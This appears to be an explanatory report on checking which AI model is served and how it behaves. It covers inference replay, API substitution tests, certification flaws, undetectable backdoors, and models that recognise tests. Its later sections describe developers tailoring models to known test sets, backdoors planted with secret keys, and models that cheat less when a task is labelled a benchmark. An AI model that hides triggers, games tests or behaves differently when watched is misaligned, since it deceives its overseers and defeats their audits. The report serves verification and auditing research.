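Cankaya ran models from the Mistral, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM families on rented Nvidia GPUs with ordinary software. Repeated runs under the same conditions nearly always gave identical results, down to the last bit. The exceptions were some compressed models, including Kimi-K2-Thinking, whose software adds partial results in whatever order they finish. Nobody can reproduce that order later, but Cankaya reports that models are now rarely run with this type of software. The number of other users' requests made a difference to the results, but their contents never did.

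The verifier doesn't need the same chips either. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia GPUs on ordinary processors. For one of the two main parts of a layer in Qwen3-4B, its output matched all 71 million intermediate values at a length of 4,000 tokens. For the other part, it matched every value on four types of GPU. This could matter to a state that doesn't trust the other side's AI chips, because it could do the checking on processors it trusts.

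Imitating a GPU is slow, so the verifier would check only a random sample. For a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, the arithmetic alone for re-running 3,200 answers of typical length per day would occupy about three large server processors. Imitating the GPU multiplies this by at least ten, so the verifier would need 30 or more. Cankaya expects the verifier to need "tens to hundreds" of processors, but by the paper's figures, checking ten times as many answers of 100,000 tokens each would take thousands.

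Developers could instead use software that always adds numbers in the same order, however many requests arrive. An early version slowed models by about 20 per cent, although the developer DeepSeek reports very little slowdown for its V4 models. But Cankaya points out that fixing the order also hides any extra requests a developer secretly adds to a batch. With ordinary software, those requests usually change the rounding of the declared answers, which a verifier can notice.

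Exact replay has been shown only on Nvidia chips, and only for running models, not training them. Training uses more of the operations whose order nobody can reproduce. The imitation program doesn't yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which include most leading models, though Cankaya expects that supporting them will require no new kinds of arithmetic.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) lists more things to record, including the order of requests and what the system had stored from earlier ones. Even a complete record doesn't guarantee an exact match, according to the paper. An honest developer who loses one of these details could therefore fail the check. Exact replay seems most useful where the developer has agreed to keep these records from the start, as it would under a treaty.

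### Testing through the public interface

An outsider with no special access can still ask the model questions and study its answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared the main ways of doing this and found weaknesses in all of them. Asking a model its name doesn't work well, because the provider can give it hidden instructions to claim another identity. Programs trained to recognise a model's style distinguished original models from compressed ones with only 48 to 52 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50.

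Some interfaces also return the probability of each token, which is much more informative than the text alone. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that an outsider can use these probabilities to detect a single step of extra training. But of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a large marketplace for AI models, only 23 per cent returned them, and a provider can stop returning them.

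The strongest recent test that uses only text is *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies. It looks for a provider that sends only some requests to a cheaper model. The auditor sends 200 ordinary questions, then uses its own copy of the claimed model to calculate how surprising each answer is:

z = Σₜ (sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σₜ σₜ²).

Here sₜ measures how unlikely token t is under the claimed model, Hₜ is the average value of sₜ under that model, and σₜ² is its variance. An answer from the claimed model should score near zero, and the test flags any answer that scores above 3 as unusual.

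Honest providers use different settings, which can make all their answers look slightly unusual. The auditor therefore adjusts the temperature in the calculation until the average score is close to zero. It then raises an alarm if there are more odd answers than any of 16 to 19 legitimate set-ups would normally produce.

The researchers collected nearly 144,000 answers from commercial services. For 26 honest services, the test's false alarm rate was at most 6.9 per cent. The table shows how often the test caught a provider that claimed to serve Qwen3.8-27B with its usual settings but sent some requests to another model.

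| Substitute | 5% of requests | 10% of requests | 25% of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Smaller model from the same family | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Previous version, from an outside provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Previous version, from its developer's platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |

This is a large improvement, since two earlier tests caught none of the 10 per cent substitutions when compared under the same rules. An audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took two to eight minutes on one GPU. But the last row shows a serious failure. The test almost completely missed the previous version when it came from the developer's own platform, and doubling the number of questions did not help at a 10 per cent rate. An auditor would want to catch a developer who quietly kept an older model in service.

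The test also isn't meant to catch compression to 8 bits, which it accepts as legitimate. And the auditor needs the weights of the claimed model. *KBF* (2026) avoids this requirement by using a trusted route to record a fingerprint of what a model does and doesn't know, then comparing later answers with it. An auditor could record such a fingerprint on the day the model is tested.

All these tests depend on the provider not recognising them. Cai and colleagues warn that a provider could spot well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the real model. *CertClaim* (2026), which checks services that write software, found that two altered models could escape detection only if the provider recognised most of the test requests. To prevent this, it draws test tasks from the same software projects that customers are working on, which makes the auditor hard to identify.

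### Anthropic's work on provable inference

Developers themselves have reason to check which model is running, since an intruder or a dishonest employee might alter it. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes this check as commercially valuable and probably achievable with current methods.

In April 2026, Anthropic set a public goal of building a prototype of "provable inference" by 30 September (*Previous goals*, 2026). The prototype would sign a model's outputs in a way that ties them to a particular set of weights. Anthropic said it was concerned that very capable attackers might one day modify its models after training, to sabotage its work or make the models serve the attackers' goals.

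On 19 October, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) reported that the company had built a prototype that works on its live service and checks whether outputs come from a specific set of weights. Anthropic had also begun signing all its internal token traffic, which exposed one very rare and harmless fault. A signature can show that the tokens haven't changed since a server signed them, but it doesn't by itself show which weights produced them, so the prototype's check on the weights matters more.

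Anthropic now calls the project "inference verification", because it thinks it can be confident in its outputs without a formal proof of each one. That is reasonable for a company guarding against intruders, since it can inspect its own weights and servers. But the October update gives no error rates and doesn't explain how an auditor or a customer could run the check.

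## Can a model pass an honest check and still misbehave?

A model may behave differently with its users than it did in testing, even if the chips are secure, the proof software has no flaws, and the developer sells exactly the model that the verifier tested. The verifier knows only how the model answered the test questions. The developer may have built the model to suit the test, or the model may contain a hidden trigger that no test question sets off, or it may detect that it is being tested.

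### A certificate for one set of questions

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurance company that wants to save money by rejecting valid claims. An auditor demands a zero-knowledge proof that the company's model decides at least 95 per cent of the test cases correctly. If the company knows the test cases before it commits to a model, it can prepare one that gets those cases right and rejects nearly all other claims. The proof is valid, and the company never switches models. It can even prove that it trained the model correctly on the data it committed to.

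The researchers tried this on six public datasets covering subjects such as income, credit and crime. The test set usually contained 1,000 records, and they held back 30 per cent of the data to see how each model handled fresh records. One model scored over 99 per cent on the test set and under 30 per cent on fresh records from the same source. In fairness tests, models treated men and women almost identically on the test set and almost as differently as possible on fresh records. The method could work even with knowledge of only part of the test set. Two standard statistical tests for comparing training data with test data regularly failed to detect anything wrong.

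Most of these experiments used decision trees, with some preliminary results for neural networks and none for language models. But language models can also do well on a public benchmark by memorising it, so there is little reason to think they are immune.

Luck and colleagues then examined nine published certification systems and found six at least partly vulnerable. For example, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2020) suggested that a developer could prove a decision tree's accuracy on a public dataset, which the developer would have seen in advance. Kang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022) avoided the problem by making the developer commit to the model before the client reveals the test.

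| System | What it certifies | Vulnerable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Accuracy | If the test set is public | No rule that the commitment comes first |
| zkCNN | Accuracy | If the test set is public | Same |
| ezDPS | Accuracy | If the test set is public | Same |
| Confidential-PROFITT | Fairness between groups | Yes | The developer supplies the data |
| P2NIA | Fairness between groups | Yes | The developer supplies the data |
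| Confidential-DPproof | Privacy of the training data | Yes | The developer chooses the training data |
| Kang and colleagues | Accuracy | No | The commitment comes first |
| OATH | Fairness between groups | No | It also checks real customers' requests |
| FairProof | Fairness to individuals | No | Each customer gets a separate certificate |

The problem is that these systems prove a narrower statement than an auditor needs, not that their cryptography is at fault. Let ê(h) be the share of the n test cases that model h gets wrong, and e(h) the share it would get wrong among all the cases it might be given. The accuracy proofs show that ê(h) is below some limit t, but the auditor wants to know about e(h). Luck and colleagues therefore propose a stronger definition of soundness, under which a model whose e(h) is clearly too high must almost always fail the check, whatever the developer does.

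Their protocol achieves this by fixing the order of events:

1. The developer commits to the model.
2. The auditor draws a fresh random sample of cases and sends it to the developer.
3. The developer proves in zero knowledge that the committed model does well enough on that sample.

The developer can't tailor the model to cases that the auditor has not yet chosen. A model that is right 30 per cent of the time will score about 30 per cent on the sample. To allow for chance, the auditor adds a margin δ and accepts the model if ê(h) ≤ t + δ. A model whose true error rate e(h) exceeds t + 2δ then passes with a probability of roughly

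2e^(−2nδ²)

at most. With a limit of 5 per cent, a margin of 2 percentage points and 10,000 cases, the auditor accepts up to 7 per cent errors and can conclude that the true rate is no more than 9 per cent. The chance of wrongly passing a worse model is about 2e^(−8), or 0.07 per cent. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. At FlashProve's speed, proving 10,000 one-token answers would take about 26 hours on one GPU.

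This is a convincing fix for accuracy and fairness, but it takes work to maintain. The developer sees the sample during the proof, so the auditor must find a new one for every audit, or else hide the questions with multi-party computation or check real users' requests instead. The sample also has to resemble the cases the model will be used on. An insurer's past claims are a reasonable guide to its future ones, but nobody has a representative list of everything people will ask a chatbot.

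The protocol doesn't fix Confidential-DPproof, which certifies that a model reveals little about any one person in its training data. With Confidential-DPproof, the developer has to choose the data, so the auditor can't replace it with a fresh sample. Luck and colleagues suggest that the people whose records the developer uses could sign them, but leave the details to future work.

### Backdoors that nobody can find

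A random sample measures a model's average behaviour. It reveals almost nothing about how the model behaves on inputs so rare that the sample is unlikely to include any, so a developer can hide bad behaviour on those inputs.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key work out how to change a few minor details of an application, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it. The bank's accuracy tests look normal because ordinary applications almost never contain details that trigger the backdoor.

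"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" first proves that a developer can use digital signatures to add a backdoor to any model, which only someone with a secret key can use. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ. The proof needs only the standard assumption that some calculations are easy to do but infeasible to reverse. A tester who can only query the model therefore can't feasibly detect the backdoor, but someone who examined the weights might.

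Their stronger theorem covers a detector that has all the weights and the training data. Let D be any efficient program that examines a model and outputs 1 if it suspects a backdoor. The theorem states that

|Pr[D(backdoored model) = 1] − Pr[D(clean model) = 1]| ≤ ε,

where ε is too small to matter. D therefore raises the alarm about equally often for both kinds of model, which makes it useless. The proof relies on several assumptions:

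- The network has a single hidden layer, whose weights are random numbers that training leaves unchanged.
- The developer controls those random numbers, though it otherwise follows the agreed training method on the agreed data.
- Certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. One version relies on lattice problems, the basis of much of the encryption meant to resist quantum computers, and another on the difficulty of finding a pattern hidden in random data.
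- The detector has a realistic amount of computing time.

Even a perfect proof of training would miss this backdoor if it didn't also cover the random numbers. The verifier could supply them, or several parties could generate them together. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that these precautions work only when the developer is following a method that someone else specified. Leading AI companies design their own training methods, which gives them many other places to hide something.

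The theorem does not show that anyone can hide a backdoor this well in a modern language model. Researchers have since extended it in theory to language models, using a technique that disguises how a program works, but *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that this technique remains impractical. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that a backdoor in a network with many layers can make two very different inputs produce almost the same output, and that even a detector with unlimited computing power could barely distinguish the altered model from a clean one. But the result requires the first layer to consist of fixed random weights and the later layers to meet strict mathematical conditions.

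The question is open for networks trained in the usual way. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes a backdoor in modern networks that withstood the defences tested against it, but does not prove that the backdoor is undetectable. Such a proof would probably require a mathematical description of the weights that training produces, which nobody has.

Some later results are better for the defender. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) is about backdoors that an attacker plants only through the labels on training examples. If the model can learn the secret rule from those examples, a defender with the weights and the same number of labelled examples of the trigger can learn it too, by repeating the attacker's training. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights were consistent with this. However, the result doesn't cover the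 2022 backdoors, and an auditor would rarely have examples of an undiscovered trigger.

It may also be possible to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a program that adds numbers correctly except in a few cases. To add 20 and 30, the user picks a random number, say 17, and has the program calculate 20 + 17, 30 − 17 and then the sum of the two results. The answer is still 50, but the program never adds 20 and 30 directly, so an error planted in that sum has no effect. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common answer makes a mistake very unlikely.

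This method doesn't require access to the weights, so it would suit a secret audit. But the proofs apply only where the correct answers follow fairly simple mathematical functions, and there is no known way to split a question about chemistry or law into random parts like this.

### Models that recognise a test

A model can also behave differently in a test without its developer intending it to. Recent system cards, the documents in which developers describe their tests of a new model, report that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 5 largely distinguished tests from real use, though the effect on its behaviour had so far been modest. OpenAI has also found that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety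 tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

The most detailed figures come from the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, as reported in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). In 43 per cent of the test transcripts, internal signs that the model recognised the test were connected to something it chose to do, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema criticises the card for giving almost no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

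*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment using a task that tempts a model to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the instructions began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers only one task. An auditor who used only the labelled version of the task could have correctly proved that Fable 5.2 cheated in 7 per cent of runs, and would have missed the 34 per cent rate without the label.

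Developers sometimes distrust such scores themselves. Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had often said that it recognised the scenarios. Anthropic therefore did not trust the results to represent how the model would behave in a real situation (quoted in Willison, 2025). A valid zero-knowledge proof of those results would not have made them any more informative about that behaviour.

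### Secret questions and hidden weights

Keeping the questions secret stops a developer from preparing a model for them. Such preparation was the weakness in the systems that Luck and colleagues examined, and preventing it is a good reason to prefer a double-blind test in an enclave to a zero-knowledge proof that shows the developer every question. The evaluator can also reuse the questions, provided the enclave keeps them secret.

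Secrecy helps much less with the other two problems. A secret question is no more likely than a public one to contain a backdoor's trigger. Even if the developer never sees the questions, the model has to process them, so it can still detect that they look like a test. Making the questions realistic helps more with this than keeping them secret. Checking a random sample of real users' requests would be better still, since those are not tests, but it would expose users' data to the audit.

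An auditor who sees only a model's answers also misses evidence. A model's behaviour varies with its surroundings, so no outside test can cover everything it might do. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* that auditors who can examine a model's internal activity have a better chance of finding hidden abilities and backdoors. The paper doesn't measure how many more problems such auditors find.

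A model can suspect that it is being tested without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that in 6.5 per cent of the model's turns in simulated conversations and tasks, only its internal activity showed that it suspected a test. In another 1.1 per cent, it stated its suspicion in words. Someone who read only the words would therefore have missed about six in seven of the turns with clear signs of suspicion. Anthropic reports that a later model, Mythos 5, also does not always put such suspicions into words.

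This is a strong argument for letting auditors use tools that read a model's internal activity. An enclave can run these tools without revealing the weights to the auditor. Zero-knowledge proofs are less suitable. A developer could use one to prove the result of a measurement both sides had agreed on, but an auditor looking for something unexpected has to choose each measurement after seeing the result of the last one.

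The 2022 theorem shows that even an auditor who can see every weight could miss a backdoor in at least some networks. Researchers also can't yet use most of a large model's internal activity to reliably predict what it will do.

### What a secret check can settle

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) treats a proof as evidence about a well-defined calculation. An auditor then uses that evidence to judge whether a company has followed the rules. The table applies this distinction between evidence and judgment to the claims a verifier might want to check, again assuming that the equipment and the mathematics work.

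| Claim | What a secret check can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| This is the declared model | Yes or no | How the model behaves |
| Training used less than a set amount of computing | The amount used in the declared work | Work on undeclared chips |
| The model scored below 20 per cent on a test | Yes or no | Its answers to other questions |
| The model is accurate for its users | Average accuracy, within a margin, from a fresh random sample | Rare inputs and new kinds of use |
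| The model has a dangerous ability | Yes, if it succeeds once under fair conditions | How easily others could use the ability |
| The model lacks a dangerous ability | The agreed attempts failed | Whether a better attempt would succeed |
| The model has no backdoor | The agreed searches found none | Backdoors that the searches can't detect |
| The model does not intend harm | Nothing conclusive today | Almost everything |

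One verified success proves that a model has a dangerous ability, but failed attempts can't rule that ability out. Checking a model without revealing it can therefore give a regulator firm grounds to stop its sale, but never equally firm grounds to call it safe.

Writing about treaties, Scher and Thiergart similarly conclude that many important properties might remain impossible to verify even if engineers solved the problems of security and of identifying the model, because the science of testing AI is still at an early stage. A treaty can partly avoid this problem by limiting things that a verifier can measure, such as computing power or scores on a named test.

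Developers have far more access than any outside verifier, but they also rely on judgement. Anthropic had its models' weights, the training records and its own staff's tests. By September 2026 it had raised its estimate of the risk that its models' own behaviour would cause a catastrophe from "very low" to "low", because recent incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.
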